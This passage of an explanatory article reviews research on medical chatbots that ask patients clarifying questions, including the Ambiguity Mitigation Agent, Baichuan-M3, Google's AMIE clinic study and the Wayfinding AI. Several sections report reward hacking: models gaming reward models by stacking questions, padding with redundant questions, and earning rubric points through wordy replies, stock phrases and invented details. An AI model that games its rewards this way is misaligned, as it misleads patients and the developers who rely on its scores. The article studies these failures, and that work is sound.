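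A single remaining diagnosis counts as an answer. If several remain, the program looks for a broader family of illness that includes at least half of the original list. If it finds one, it passes on the remaining diagnoses as a partial answer. Otherwise, it abstains. It also abstains if it found no diagnoses to begin with.

These rules let a developer see why the agent asked each question and what the reply ruled out. But replies can only remove diagnoses from the list, so if the first message doesn't suggest the right one, nothing the patient says later can add it.

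### Measuring what a question tells you

In step 3, the agent uses a standard measure called information gain. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design* is one of many recent papers to use it, and *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces its use in choosing experiments to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956. It starts from entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits:

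**H = −Σ p · log₂ p**

Here p is the weight of each diagnosis, and Σ means adding up over all of them. Four equally likely diagnoses have an entropy of 2 bits, two have 1 bit, and a single certain diagnosis has 0 bits. The information gain of a question is the entropy before asking it minus the average entropy after the reply, with each possible reply weighted by its probability.

Suppose someone reports a headache and the list contains tension headache, migraine, sinusitis and subarachnoid haemorrhage, the brain bleed from the Oxford trial. The links in this example are simplified.

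| Question | Linked diagnoses | Left after "yes" | Left after "no" | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does light bother you? | Migraine, brain bleed | 2 | 2 | 1 bit |
| Did the pain peak within seconds? | Brain bleed | 1 | 3 | 0.81 bits |
| Does your head hurt? | All four | 4 | 0 | 0 bits |

The first question always leaves two diagnoses, so entropy falls from 2 bits to 1. The second has a one-in-four chance of leaving one diagnosis and a three-in-four chance of leaving three, which have an entropy of 1.58 bits. Its gain is therefore 2 − (¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1.58) = 0.81 bits. The third can't separate the diagnoses, so the agent would never ask it.

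The agent would first ask whether light bothers the person. If the person says yes, only migraine and the brain bleed remain, and the next question can be about how fast the pain came on. If the person says no, the agent permanently rules out the brain bleed. But light doesn't bother everyone with a brain bleed, so a truthful "no" could remove the most dangerous diagnosis.

A program can use information gain without a knowledge graph. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) estimated it from a language model's own predictions and reported large improvements in the game Twenty Questions. The agent's graph supplies the possible diagnoses and the symptoms that separate them.

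### Uncertainty and danger

Information gain measures how much a reply narrows the list, but not whether the narrowing matters to the patient. Viral sinusitis and a viral sore throat usually call for the same care at home, so telling them apart seldom changes the advice. When it doesn't, a question that separates them is worth nothing by the value-of-asking formula given earlier. It would still gain a full bit, as much as a question that separated acid reflux from a heart attack.

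*Beyond Uncertainty Reduction* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called CaRDI, designed to correct this. For each point where it could stop, CaRDI estimates a "clinical loss" that combines the risk that its leading diagnosis is wrong with the risk that its final list omits a plausible alternative. Severe illnesses count for more in the second risk. CaRDI asks another question only if the expected drop in loss is greater than the penalty for asking it.

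In a test on 490 patient records, choosing questions by this loss instead of entropy reduced the loss by 21.5%. The leading diagnosis was no more accurate, at 96.4% with risk-based planning and 96.6% without it. The improvement came from keeping dangerous alternatives on the list. The rate of severe diseases left out fell from 39.0% to 29.9%. Zhou and colleagues defined the loss and chose its severity weights, so a system built to minimise it should do well on it. Still, the result shows that two systems can be equally accurate but differ in how often they overlook severe diseases.

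### The diagnosis test

Abbasian and colleagues tested the agent on 1,034 cases from 451 synthetic patients, created by a program that simulates medical records. The cases covered 32 diagnoses and averaged about eight symptoms each. The researchers hid roughly half of the symptoms at random and kept only cases whose remaining symptoms fitted several diagnoses.

When the agent asked about a symptom, a program checked the full record and replied yes or no. The five chatbots were Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Mistral Large, Claude Opus 4.8 and Llama 3.3 70B. Each also answered the cases without new information, both directly and after rephrasing the query.

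The researchers scored the answers at three levels: the broad category of illness, its group in the ICD (the international system of disease codes), and the exact name. The table gives the range across the chatbots. The "no questions" columns cover both direct and rephrased answers.

| Level | First diagnosis, no questions | First diagnosis, agent | Top five, no questions | Top five, agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
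| Broad category | 75–84% | 89–91% | 93–97% | 93–94% |
| ICD group | 27–46% | 79–81% | 56–68% | 92% |
| Exact name | 0.6–11% | 58–71% | 2–16% | 91% |

The top-five scores without questions come close to measuring correct nonsense. The chatbots nearly always named the right kind of illness, which fits everyone with similar visible symptoms, but much less often the patient's specific illness, because the facts that would have identified it were hidden. Rephrasing the query made little difference on average, as one would expect if the problem was missing facts rather than unclear wording.

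But the scores for exact names exaggerate the problem. An answer had to match the name in the record word for word, apart from capital letters and spacing. A chatbot that wrote "acute sinusitis" when the record listed "viral sinusitis" would get no credit. Chatbots using the agent chose from names in the graph, while those working alone never saw a list of accepted names.

Viral sinusitis was the right answer in 300 of the 1,034 cases, so a program that always gave this answer would score 29% for its first diagnosis. Without the agent, every chatbot scored 11% or less. GPT-5.5 got only 1.6% right, and it seems much more likely that it used different names than that it knows so little about common infections.

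The ICD scores are a fairer guide because they depend less on wording. When the chatbots answered directly, their top five included the right category but not the right ICD group in about 26% to 36% of cases. With the agent, this fell to 2% or 3%. These figures come from subtracting the published scores and assume that an answer in the right ICD group is also in the right category. They suggest that roughly three in ten direct answers were correct but too general, a serious problem but far smaller than the exact-name scores imply.

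Even this measures how general the diagnosis was rather than the advice. Viral sinusitis, viral sore throat and acute bronchitis made up 67.8% of the cases. All three usually clear up without specific treatment, so a chatbot could have given many of these patients good advice without knowing which one they had.

### What the agent had besides the answers

The chatbots using the agent had several advantages that didn't come from the patient's replies. They received a short list of possible diagnoses and had to choose from it. When the agent had narrowed the list to one diagnosis, the prompt included an instruction to "always confirm it" if it matched the evidence. When several remained, the prompt included hand-written medical rules, including one to prefer viral to bacterial sinusitis unless certain signs were present. That rule is medically reasonable, but it also favours the most common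 answer in the test.

The test didn't include a chatbot that received the list and the rules without the patient's replies, so we can't tell how much the questions added. The list alone might help a lot. If the right diagnosis is on a list of eight, a chatbot that picks five at random will include it 62.5% of the time.

The agent also made the chatbots perform much more alike. Their scores for the first diagnosis at the ICD level ranged from 27% to 46% when they answered directly, but from 79% to 81% with the agent. Llama 3.3 70B, an older model, had the highest score and beat GPT-5.5 by 71.1% to 62.1% on exact names. This is useful to a developer who wants to run a cheap model. It also suggests that the agent had done most of the diagnostic work before the chatbot saw the case.

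Abstaining explains little of the improvement. The agent abstained in 35 cases (3.4%), which count as wrong in the table. Excluding them raises the scores for an exact first diagnosis by only about two points.

### The food test

For the second test, Abbasian and colleagues used 487 questions about whether a food was safe for a particular person. They removed the person's health condition from each question, so "Can I eat white rice with chicken curry? I have type 2 diabetes" would lose its second sentence. The agent's food graph links foods to ingredients, ingredients to properties such as high sodium, and those properties to the conditions that make them risky.

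The agent first looked up every condition that could make the food unsafe, then asked about either a family of conditions or a single one, whichever would narrow the list most. It had no fixed limit on questions, but asked 5.96 on average and never more than 11. If the person had a risky condition and no exception applied, the agent told the chatbot that the food was unsafe.

In this test, the chatbots that answered directly were told the person's condition in their prompts, so they weren't missing any patient context. The agent had to discover the condition. The table shows the number of errors in each case. The refusals are calculated from the published rates.

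| Model | Unsafe foods missed, of 186: direct → agent | Safe foods refused, of 301: direct → agent | Correlation score: direct → agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22 → 14 | 35 → 38 | 0.757 → 0.783 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42 → 6 | 49 → 34 | 0.607 → 0.837 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 → 26 | 46 → 21 | 0.799 → 0.795 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 → 8 | 71 → 56 | 0.701 → 0.750 |
| Mistral Large | 9 → 9 | 64 → 57 | 0.718 → 0.741 |

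The last column is the Matthews correlation coefficient, which accounts for both kinds of error. A score of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The agent improved the coefficient for four of the five models.

Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception. Its correlation scores with and without the agent were almost equal, but with the agent it missed 21 more unsafe foods and refused 25 fewer safe ones. Direct answering was therefore better if missing an unsafe food is at least 1.2 times as bad as refusing a safe one, and for someone with a food allergy it is surely much worse than that.

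The four improvements can't show that asking beats not asking, because the direct chatbots already had the facts. The agent's rules about food are a more likely explanation. Its prompts also listed specific dangers, such as raw fish in pregnancy, while the direct prompt asked for a one-word verdict. The researchers determined the correct answers using a food-safety graph built from the same sources as the agent's own graph, which may have favored the agent.

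The test does show that the agent could recover the missing context. It completed its questioning in 485 of 487 cases, and the chatbots then did about as well as when they were told the condition at the start, or better. But asking six yes-or-no questions is a slow way to learn that someone has diabetes, and a single question such as "Do you have any health conditions or allergies?" might have been enough.

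### Against a chatbot that asks its own questions

A fair test would let the same chatbot choose its own questions, with the same cases, simulated patient and five-question limit. Both versions would see the list of accepted diagnoses, or neither would, and the grader would accept different names for the same illness. To find the source of any advantage, researchers could add a version that received the graph's list but no replies, and one that asked random questions from the graph.

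*MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) came close to this. The system uses a language model to suggest possible diagnoses and questions, then chooses between the questions by a form of information gain. It treats two kinds of pneumonia as more alike than pneumonia and a heart attack, so a question that only separates similar illnesses scores lower. The researchers tested it on 469 cases with most of the details hidden, comparing it with a model that answered at once and one that asked its own questions. The grader allowed for differences in medical terms.

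MedClarify's first diagnosis was right 26.9 percentage points more often than when the model answered at once, but only 5.7 points more often than when the model asked its own questions. So about 21 of the 27 points came from being able to ask at all. On the MediQ cases with GPT-5.1, MedClarify's advantage over the self-questioning model was 2.3 points, or three cases out of 129. The test of the Ambiguity Mitigation Agent didn't include a self-questioning chatbot, so a benefit that comes mostly from asking could be mistaken for a benefit of the selection method.

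One case shows how better question selection can change a diagnosis. A 50-year-old man had severe pain in his lower chest. The model choosing its own questions asked ten, mostly about the heart and lungs, asked twice about differences in his pulse, and settled on a heart problem. MedClarify also asked about nausea, vomiting and alcohol, and correctly diagnosed acute pancreatitis.

*MedKGI* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect with a small model, Qwen3-8B. Its system, which uses both a knowledge graph and information gain, got 69.8% of one set of exam cases right, compared with 61.3% for the best rival systems that could ask questions. When the system picked symptoms from the graph at random, its accuracy fell to 31.1%, below the 44.3% it achieved with no graph. A graph of correct medical facts can therefore make a system less accurate if the system chooses its questions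 badly. With another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, however, the *MedKGI* system scored slightly below two rivals on a set of Chinese exam cases.

### Illnesses and people outside the graph

In *Think Like a Doctor*, Won, Kook and Jo (2026) tested a graph of 338 diseases on harder simulated patients, which they built from real emergency department records and told to describe their symptoms vaguely, as in "my belly feels weird". GPT-4.1-mini questioned these patients with and without the graph. Its first diagnosis was right about 14% of the time without the graph and 22% with it, rising to 24% when a separate trained model narrowed the list of diseases. Conversations that used the graph were about twice as long.

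About 26% of the patients whose records named a disease had one that wasn't in the graph. Won and colleagues ran a separate test on such patients, and the original system never found the right disease. Adding an "Other" option let the system recognise that about 90% of them had a disease outside the graph. But its first diagnosis was then right for only 12% of the patients whose diseases were in the graph, down from 25%.

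The Ambiguity Mitigation Agent has a far larger graph, with 129,815 diagnoses but only 82,813 links between diagnoses and symptoms. At least 47,000 diagnoses therefore have no symptom attached, and the agent can never suggest them. The agent has no "Other" option either. It can abstain when its questions don't narrow the options to one diagnosis or family, but if the right diagnosis is missing and one wrong diagnosis remains, it will treat that as the answer.

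*Ambiguity Mitigator*, UCI Future Health's page on the project, describes the aim as building agents that recognise when a question is incomplete. Neither test fully measures this ability. The researchers deliberately made every query incomplete, so a system that always asked questions would never have been wrong to do so.

The simulated patients also never made a mistake, and the agent depends heavily on that. If a person who takes apixaban said no to a question about blood thinners, the agent would permanently delete the relevant possibility, just as it deleted the brain bleed for the headache patient. Abbasian and colleagues acknowledge that a single wrong reply can mislead the agent. They propose gradually changing a diagnosis's weight instead of deleting it, so that a later reply could bring it back. They also suggest checking a patient's medical records before asking.

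## Baichuan-M3 and AMIE: models trained to take a medical history

The Ambiguity Mitigation Agent uses a fixed program to choose questions because language models choose them badly. Another approach is to train the models to take better histories. Baichuan trained Baichuan-M3 on consultations with simulated patients, and on the company's own benchmark it covered more of the expected questions than GPT-5.2 or experienced doctors did. Google tested its history-taking system, AMIE, on 98 real patients of a Boston clinic, and the physicians who reviewed the conversations rated nearly all of them favourably. Neither company has shown that its system improves patient care.

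### Why ordinary training favours an immediate answer

Developers often finish a chatbot's training with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the better of two replies, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The reward model usually scores a single reply, so the score doesn't reflect what happens later in the conversation.

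*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) calls this approach "myopic reward maximization" and notes that a chatbot without enough information might do better to ask the user for details. In the invented headache example, recommending paracetamol to everyone was worth 7 and asking about medicines first was worth 9.7, but the chatbot gets the 9.7 only with its second reply, after the person has answered. If the reward model gives the recommendation 7 and the question alone 0, the chatbot learns not to ask.

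One remedy is to judge a question by the answer it leads to. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024), a simulated user answers the model's question, and the preferred first reply is the one that eventually gets that user the answer they expected. If asking and answering directly do equally well, the direct answer is preferred, which discourages unnecessary questions. For example, if paracetamol were the best advice for everybody, asking first would lead to the same advice, so the direct answer would be preferred. The researchers also used different simulated users for training and testing, so that a model couldn't do well just by learning one simulator's habits.

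Training on whole conversations doesn't guarantee good questions, so a developer who rewards questions still has to specify which ones are worth asking. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), researchers trained a model on simulated multi-turn conversations and tracked its results on MindEval, a test of mental health support. The MindEval results improved at first and then got worse, while the reward model's scores kept rising. The trained model had learned habits that the reward model scored highly, such as stacking several questions in one message and offering the user a set of options.

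### How Baichuan-M3 practises

*Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the consultation into four stages: questioning the patient, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests and making a final diagnosis. Each stage has its own reward, so the model can earn credit for taking a good history even if its final diagnosis is wrong.

The patient is a simulator with a written profile. In 75% of practice consultations, the model starts from the beginning and the patient only answers its questions. The other 25% start partway through, with a scripted exchange in which the patient interrupts, often with an anxious question about how serious the problem is or how to treat it. The model has to respond to the worry and then continue taking the history. This is useful practice because real people often want to know whether something is serious before they have said enough for anyone to tell.

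Making the simulated patients passive was a compromise. Baichuan's earlier simulator also included patients who took the initiative, but they disrupted the consultations and made the results hard to reproduce. A passive patient volunteers very little, so the model has to ask. But the simulated patient answers from a profile, so it won't forget that it takes apixaban, as a real patient might.

A language model grades the consultation against a rubric like HealthBench's, with the score scaled from 0 to 1. Only consultations that score well enough at one stage go on to the next. This keeps the model being trained from learning to diagnose from bad histories, but it may also give the model little practice at recognizing an inadequate history.

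Baichuan first trained separate specialist models for history-taking, health advice and general skills. It then trained one model to imitate all of them, and finally trained that model further with reinforcement learning while keeping its behaviour close to the specialists'.

### Crediting one question in a long consultation

A score for the whole consultation doesn't show which questions earned it. If a model asks 25 questions and does well, ordinary training encourages all 25, including any repeats. Dou and colleagues found that models could raise their scores by asking redundant questions, and they designed a training method called SPAR to prevent this. It works out a separate learning signal for each exchange with the patient:

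**A = (γ × R − μ) ÷ σ**

R is the score for the whole consultation. The model attempts the same consultation several times, and μ and σ are the average and spread (standard deviation) of the scores. γ is 1 if the exchange has no faults and lower if it has any, with only the worst fault counting. A positive A makes the model more likely to repeat what it did, and a negative A makes it less likely.

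The γ values below are examples from the paper, and the other numbers are invented. The consultation scores 0.80. The average is 0.60 with a spread of 0.10 early in training, and 0.78 with a spread of 0.04 later.

| Exchange | γ | Signal early in training | Signal later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question with no fault | 1 | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| Stiffly worded question | 0.9 | +1.2 | −1.5 |
| Repeated question | 0.1 | −5.2 | −17.5 |

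The model learns from the start not to repeat itself, even in a consultation that went well. It learns to correct stiff wording later, because this is a small fault that a good overall score outweighs at first. Once most attempts are good, stiff wording is enough to push the training signal below zero.

SPAR penalises bad questions but gives good ones no extra reward. Suppose a headache consultation succeeds because one question revealed that the patient takes apixaban. That question gets +2.0, but so does every other question without a fault, however little it contributed. A good question gets a negative signal if the consultation scored badly for other reasons. Over many consultations, useful questions should still get a higher average signal because they appear more often in successful ones.

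### What changed from Baichuan-M2

In *Baichuan-M2*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) had already trained a medical model using simulated patients and rubrics. But they wrote each rubric from the question alone, which made it predictable. The model learned to earn points with wordy replies, defensive stock phrases and invented details. This is the weakness of checklist scoring described earlier, but here the checklist was also used to train the model.

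For Baichuan-M3, the researchers kept a core rubric and added criteria for the mistakes the model was making. A program searches high-scoring replies for hidden faults and drafts new criteria, which human experts check. A new criterion takes effect only if the model often violates it, and is dropped once the model stops violating it.

The other main change was fact-checking. During training, a separate system splits each answer into claims and searches medical sources for evidence on each one. False claims carry only a small penalty until the model's answer scores well on the rubric, because an early penalty might teach the model to avoid errors by writing almost nothing. In replies to HealthBench questions, the sources contradicted 2.45% of Baichuan-M3's claims and 5.73% of Baichuan-M2's. The rate was 4.68% for a version of Baichuan-M3 trained without the fact-checking, so the checking accounts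 for most of the improvement.

Baichuan-M3 scored 65.1 on HealthBench, up from 60.1 for Baichuan-M2, and some of the largest gains were in context-seeking. Dou and colleagues attribute the gains to the practice consultations. That is plausible, since the model had practised on a different task from HealthBench. But Baichuan-M3 is about seven times as large as Baichuan-M2 (235 billion parameters against 32 billion), and a larger model might have asked more questions even without that practice.

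### ScanBench

Baichuan built its own benchmark, ScanBench, to test the whole consultation. It has 303 cases from 12 hospital departments. Each case has a checklist of 20 to 35 things to find out, and the researchers marked about half of these as critical for the diagnosis or for ruling out danger. The model questions a standardised patient, chooses tests from 38 categories, and then gives a diagnosis. GPT-4.1 checks which checklist items the model's questions covered.

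Baichuan-M3 scored 74.9 for its questioning. GPT-5.2, at its high reasoning setting, came second with 62.5. The human doctors, who had at least five years' experience at top-tier Chinese hospitals, scored more than 20 points below Baichuan-M3. The gap was widest on questions about danger signs, where Baichuan-M3 scored 75.8, the next best model 48.3 and the doctors 40.1.

These are large differences, but Baichuan chose the cases and wrote the checklists that defined good questioning. It had also trained its model on thousands of runs of a similar exercise, and GPT-5.2 presumably hadn't had that training. On OpenAI's HealthBench, Baichuan-M3 led GPT-5.2 by only 1.8 points. The two benchmarks measure different skills, so the smaller lead doesn't refute the larger one. Still, an outside group would need to run ScanBench or a similar test before anyone could rely on the ranking.

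I would be especially careful with the comparison with doctors.

ScanBench's questioning score measures coverage, so a doctor who stops asking after getting enough information loses points. But stopping early probably doesn't explain the gap between the models. Baichuan-M3's score for danger signs rose to about 70 as consultations went on, while GPT-5.2's stayed near 50 even in long ones.

### AMIE's training and its tests with actors

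Google trained the first version of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) on simulated conversations too. One language model played the patient, AMIE played the doctor, and a critic gave feedback. AMIE then repeated the consultation using the feedback, and Google trained it on the improved conversations before starting another round. AMIE learned mostly by imitating better versions of its own consultations, whereas Baichuan-M3 learned from scores.

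Google first compared AMIE with doctors in a test where actors played the patients. PYMNTS's *Google Claims Healthcare AI More Empathetic, Accurate Than Real-Life Doctors* reports that the test had 149 scenarios and that AMIE did better on 28 of 32 measures of quality. But Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* that the doctors had to work by text chat, which isn't how they normally see patients.

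Two later tests with simulated visits were closer to clinical practice. In Google Research's *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, AMIE only took the history and drafted notes and a message to the patient. An experienced physician then edited the notes and either approved the message or asked for a follow-up. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, AMIE handled several visits with each patient, and its treatment plans were no worse than those of primary care physicians.

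### The clinic study

Brodeur and colleagues ran the first study of AMIE with real patients between April and November 2025, at a primary care clinic of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Patients who had booked an urgent care appointment chatted with AMIE up to five days before the visit. AMIE asked about the problem, summarised the answers so that the patient could correct any errors, and then named possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. The physician received the transcript and a summary.

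This version of AMIE was Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5, with no extra training in medicine or history-taking. Detailed prompts led it through five phases and made it keep a running list of possible diagnoses and missing information. The study is therefore evidence of what a good general model can do with careful instructions, but it doesn't test whether Google's earlier training method works.

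Of the 114 patients who started the conversation, 100 finished it, and 98 of those went to their appointment. Most of the 14 who didn't finish had technical problems. Two others had to stop because they wanted help with a pregnancy or a mental health problem, which the study excluded. The clinic had recorded a different reason for both visits, so the reason on file for an appointment may not be what the patient wants help with.

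A physician watched each conversation live by screen sharing, with instructions to stop it if they saw a risk of harm, if AMIE was causing the patient serious distress, or if the patient asked to stop. The physicians didn't have to stop any of the 100 conversations, but the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%.

Brodeur and colleagues' March 2026 preprint reports three cases in which a physician stepped in without stopping the conversation. One physician asked about further symptoms to rule out an emergency, one clarified when the patient should seek emergency care, and one corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), written after The Lancet published the study in October, reports that physicians corrected or added to "as many as six" conversations.

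The first of those three cases matters most here because AMIE had left out something that could have changed the advice, and a doctor had to ask for it. The patient turned out not to have the dangerous condition, but a patient alone at home would have had no doctor to check for it.

### How good the histories were

Three physicians rated each conversation on criteria that examiners also use for medical trainees, and the researchers took the middle rating. For finding out the patient's main complaint, 97 of the 98 conversations got the top rating and the other got the second best. Only four conversations got an unfavourable rating for family history, two for past illnesses and one for medicines. In 43 conversations, the raters thought it was acceptable that AMIE hadn't asked about family history.

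The raters used the transcripts to judge how well AMIE asked questions, so their ratings don't establish that the patients' answers were complete. AMIE had no access to medical records, so if a patient forgot to mention apixaban when AMIE asked about medicines, the medication history could still have looked excellent. Comparing each transcript with the patient's record would have caught at least some of these omissions.

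Other facts also suggest that the ratings were generous. All eight raters were co-authors of the study, although none rated a conversation they had supervised. They also had no histories taken by doctors or by an ordinary questionnaire to compare with AMIE's. The patients gave lower ratings than the physicians on all four measures that both groups rated, including empathy and how well AMIE addressed the patients' concerns. Fewer than half of the patients thought that AMIE would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest and trustworthy.

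The people who took part may also have been easier to question than most patients. They were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, they had to use a computer instead of a phone, and the researchers paid them. Supervisors noticed that older patients took much longer because they typed slowly and had long lists of medicines. A question about medicines is most likely to change the advice for these older patients.

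### Whether the questions led to the right diagnosis

Eight weeks after the visits, the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis. It was on AMIE's list in 88 of 98 cases, in the top three in 73, and at the top in 55. Physicians then compared AMIE's list with that of the doctor who saw the patient, without knowing which was which. They thought the two were equally good in 67 cases, preferred the doctor's in 18 and AMIE's in 13. The doctors' plans for tests and treatment were more practical and better value for money than AMIE's.

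The accuracy figure is partly circular. In 52 cases no test confirmed the diagnosis, so it rested on the clinical judgement of a doctor who may have already read AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy was a little lower but still high in the 46 cases where a test did confirm the diagnosis, so the circularity can't explain most of the result. The comparison with the doctors has a similar problem, and the doctors could also examine the patient and read the medical record.

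Brodeur and colleagues also looked at how AMIE's list changed during each conversation. When AMIE reached the right diagnosis, it was often on the right track from the first exchange and improved as it asked more. When it was wrong in the end, further questions hadn't helped, yet its confidence had risen just as much. The researchers compare this to premature closure in doctors. Part of the pattern is inevitable, because they sorted the conversations by outcome. But the rising confidence is still a warning for any system that, like MediQ's best method, stops asking once its confidence is high.

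### What a benchmark and a clinic study can each establish

On ScanBench, the researchers know every fact the patient has, so they can count what a model failed to ask. They can give the same cases to any number of models and include emergencies without endangering anyone. None of this was possible in the Boston study. Clinic staff had already screened out people who needed emergency care, and the researchers switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 2.5 Flash halfway through because replies had become slow.

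But a benchmark can't show whether people will put up with the questions or whether anyone will use the answers. In Boston, no patient asked to stop, although they were paid and knew a physician was watching. The doctors returned 60 surveys, and in 16 they said they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's material before the visit. In 33 of the other 44, they said it had helped them prepare, and in 25 they said it had probably or definitely changed what they did.

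Schaekermann (2026) announced the results for Google in *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships*. The doctors said in interviews that patients arrived better organised and that they had more time for discussion. But every patient in the study used AMIE, so nobody knows how the same visits would have gone without it. The study also took place at a single hospital, Google's parent company paid for it, and many of its authors work for Google.

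*Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* describes a randomised trial in China in which 2,069 patients either did or didn't use a history-taking chatbot called PreA before seeing a specialist. Doctors spent an average of 3.14 minutes with patients who had used PreA on their own, compared with 4.41 minutes with those who hadn't used it. Patients who had used PreA also found it easier to communicate with the doctor, rating this 3.99 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.44 for those who hadn't.

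Patients spent about 3.5 minutes with the PreA chatbot, so it saved time for the doctors but not for the patients. The doctors also received PreA's suggestions for diagnoses and tests, while the reports for the control group contained only the patient's age and sex. The benefit may therefore have come from the suggestions as much as from the history. A trial comparing a chatbot's history with a written questionnaire would show more clearly what the questioning adds.

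### Ant Afu

Ant Group's consumer medical chatbot, Afu, also has a clinic mode that questions users as a doctor would in a consultation. Nobody appears to have published an independent test of it. Baichuan tested AntAngelMed, a medical model from Ant Group, and reported a score of 39.6 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 44.4 for Baichuan-M3. But Baichuan is a competitor, and the score doesn't show how well Afu questions its users. Someone using Afu at home also has no physician watching the conversation, and may not have an appointment booked for later that week.

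## Google's Wayfinding AI: how users respond to being questioned

The patients in Boston answered AMIE's questions before an appointment they had already booked. Someone who types a health question at home has made no such commitment and can ignore a chatbot's questions or leave. Sayres and colleagues at Google ran four studies of how people respond to such questions, with 163 US adults who brought their own health concerns. Participants generally liked being asked for details, but whether they answered depended a lot on where the questions appeared on the screen.

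Google published the studies in autumn 2025. The first three were rounds of interviews with 10 to 12 people, and each round led to changes in the design of a prototype, the Wayfinding AI. In the fourth study, 130 people compared the resulting prototype with an ordinary chatbot.

### Three rounds of interviews

The ten people in Study 1 wanted to know what was causing a symptom. Each tried two versions of the prototype in random order while a researcher asked about their reactions. One version listed possible causes immediately and put its questions underneath. The other asked only questions for at least four turns before naming any causes. Eight people preferred the version that asked questions first. One of them said it was more like talking to a doctor, and another was relieved not to have to work out how much information to give.

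Because the study had only ten people, the true share who would rather wait for an answer could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The more useful result may be that getting an immediate answer didn't stop people from replying to questions. All ten replied in the version that asked first, and nine did in the version that answered first.

Participants also wanted advice on managing their conditions, which these prototypes handled less well, so Google extended the Wayfinding AI to other kinds of health questions. These questions often require less detail about the person, so Google made every later version answer immediately. It did not retest the version that eight of the ten people had preferred in its later studies.

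Study 2 compared the new version with unmodified Gemini. Six people preferred the Wayfinding AI, three preferred Gemini and one had no preference. But only one of the ten participants directly answered the Wayfinding AI's questions. Its replies were long, with questions sometimes in the middle and sometimes at the end. Participants skimmed the text and either missed the questions or didn't think the answer depended on them. One described them as "rhetorical questions to consider". ChatGPT's reply about dizziness, which also put its questions at the end, may well have the same problem.

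Most participants kept asking their own questions. One asked about the best diet for healthy hair, and then whether lack of sleep causes vitamin deficiencies. Another did not answer directly but still gave some patient context, her age and sex, and told the chatbot to be more specific about what she should do.

The length of the replies may be only part of the explanation. Study 2 included people who weren't asking about the cause of a symptom, and they may have had less to gain from answering the AI's questions. Google couldn't simply shorten the replies, because participants said they valued long, comprehensive ones.

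For Study 3, Google put the questions in a consistent place and tested two layouts with 12 people. In one, the questions came directly below the answer. In the other, the conversation and the questions were on the left, and the answer was in a separate column on the right. Six people preferred two columns, four preferred one column, and one person had no preference. One person who preferred two columns said the questions seemed logical and likely to improve the answer. Another, who preferred one column, found it less confusing to read the answer directly below their own question. Google also tried hiding the answer behind a button, but some people didn't realise they could open it, and everyone preferred to see it straight away.

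### The comparison with ordinary Gemini

The version for Study 4 had two columns, with the answer always visible. Sayres and colleagues designed it to give its best answer so far at every turn, ask up to three questions, and explain how the user's last reply had changed the answer.

The 130 participants each discussed a health question with the Wayfinding AI and with unmodified Gemini 2.5 Flash, in random order, spending at least three minutes with each. Most then shared their conversations with the researchers. The Wayfinding AI asked clarifying questions in 87.7% of its first replies, compared with 8.0% for Gemini. The paper also reports 96% for the Wayfinding AI, which seems to include open-ended questions such as what the person hopes to achieve.

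Participants rated their satisfaction with each chatbot separately, then compared the two directly. The table shows where the Wayfinding AI had a statistically significant advantage.

| Measure | Rated separately | Compared directly |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Wayfinding AI | Wayfinding AI |
| Relevance of its questions | Wayfinding AI | Wayfinding AI |
| Tailoring to the person | Wayfinding AI | Wayfinding AI |
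| Understanding the person's goal | Wayfinding AI | Wayfinding AI |
| Efficiency | Wayfinding AI | No clear preference |
| Ease of use | No clear difference | No clear preference |
| Choice for a future topic | Not asked | No clear preference |

The result for question relevance means little because Gemini asked no questions in 90.1% of its first replies. Helpfulness is a fairer test, since a chatbot can be helpful without asking anything.

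The last row matters most to a company deciding whether to change its product. People found the Wayfinding AI more helpful and better tailored to them, but they weren't clearly more likely to choose it next time. The unfamiliar layout or the extra effort may have discouraged some of them. Still, the questions didn't drive people away, even though its conversations were longer.

### Which conversations became longer

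The extra length came entirely from people who wanted to know the cause of a symptom. The table gives the average number of turns per conversation.

| Type of question | Wayfinding AI | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All | 4.51 | 3.69 |
| Cause of a symptom | 4.96 | 3.29 |
| Anything else | 3.43 | 4.44 |

The difference for cause-of-symptom questions is very unlikely to be due to chance. For other questions, conversations with the Wayfinding AI were shorter, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and there were fewer than 40 such conversations with each chatbot.

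A likely explanation is that a symptom such as a headache has many possible causes, so each question prompts the user to add facts that help narrow them down. Someone who asks what a vaccine protects against mainly needs an explanation, and any further turns come from their own curiosity. One Gemini user, for example, asked about a vaccine and then about reversing type 2 diabetes. The Wayfinding AI may have discouraged such exploring, or it may have satisfied people sooner, but we can't tell which from the number of turns.

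This is a reason not to ask questions by default in every health conversation. A better rule is to ask when patient context could change the advice, whatever the topic. Asking only when the user wants to know what is causing a symptom would be too narrow. For example, "What painkiller can I take for a headache?" is a question about treatment, but the answer depends on whether the person takes apixaban.

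### Several questions, one answer

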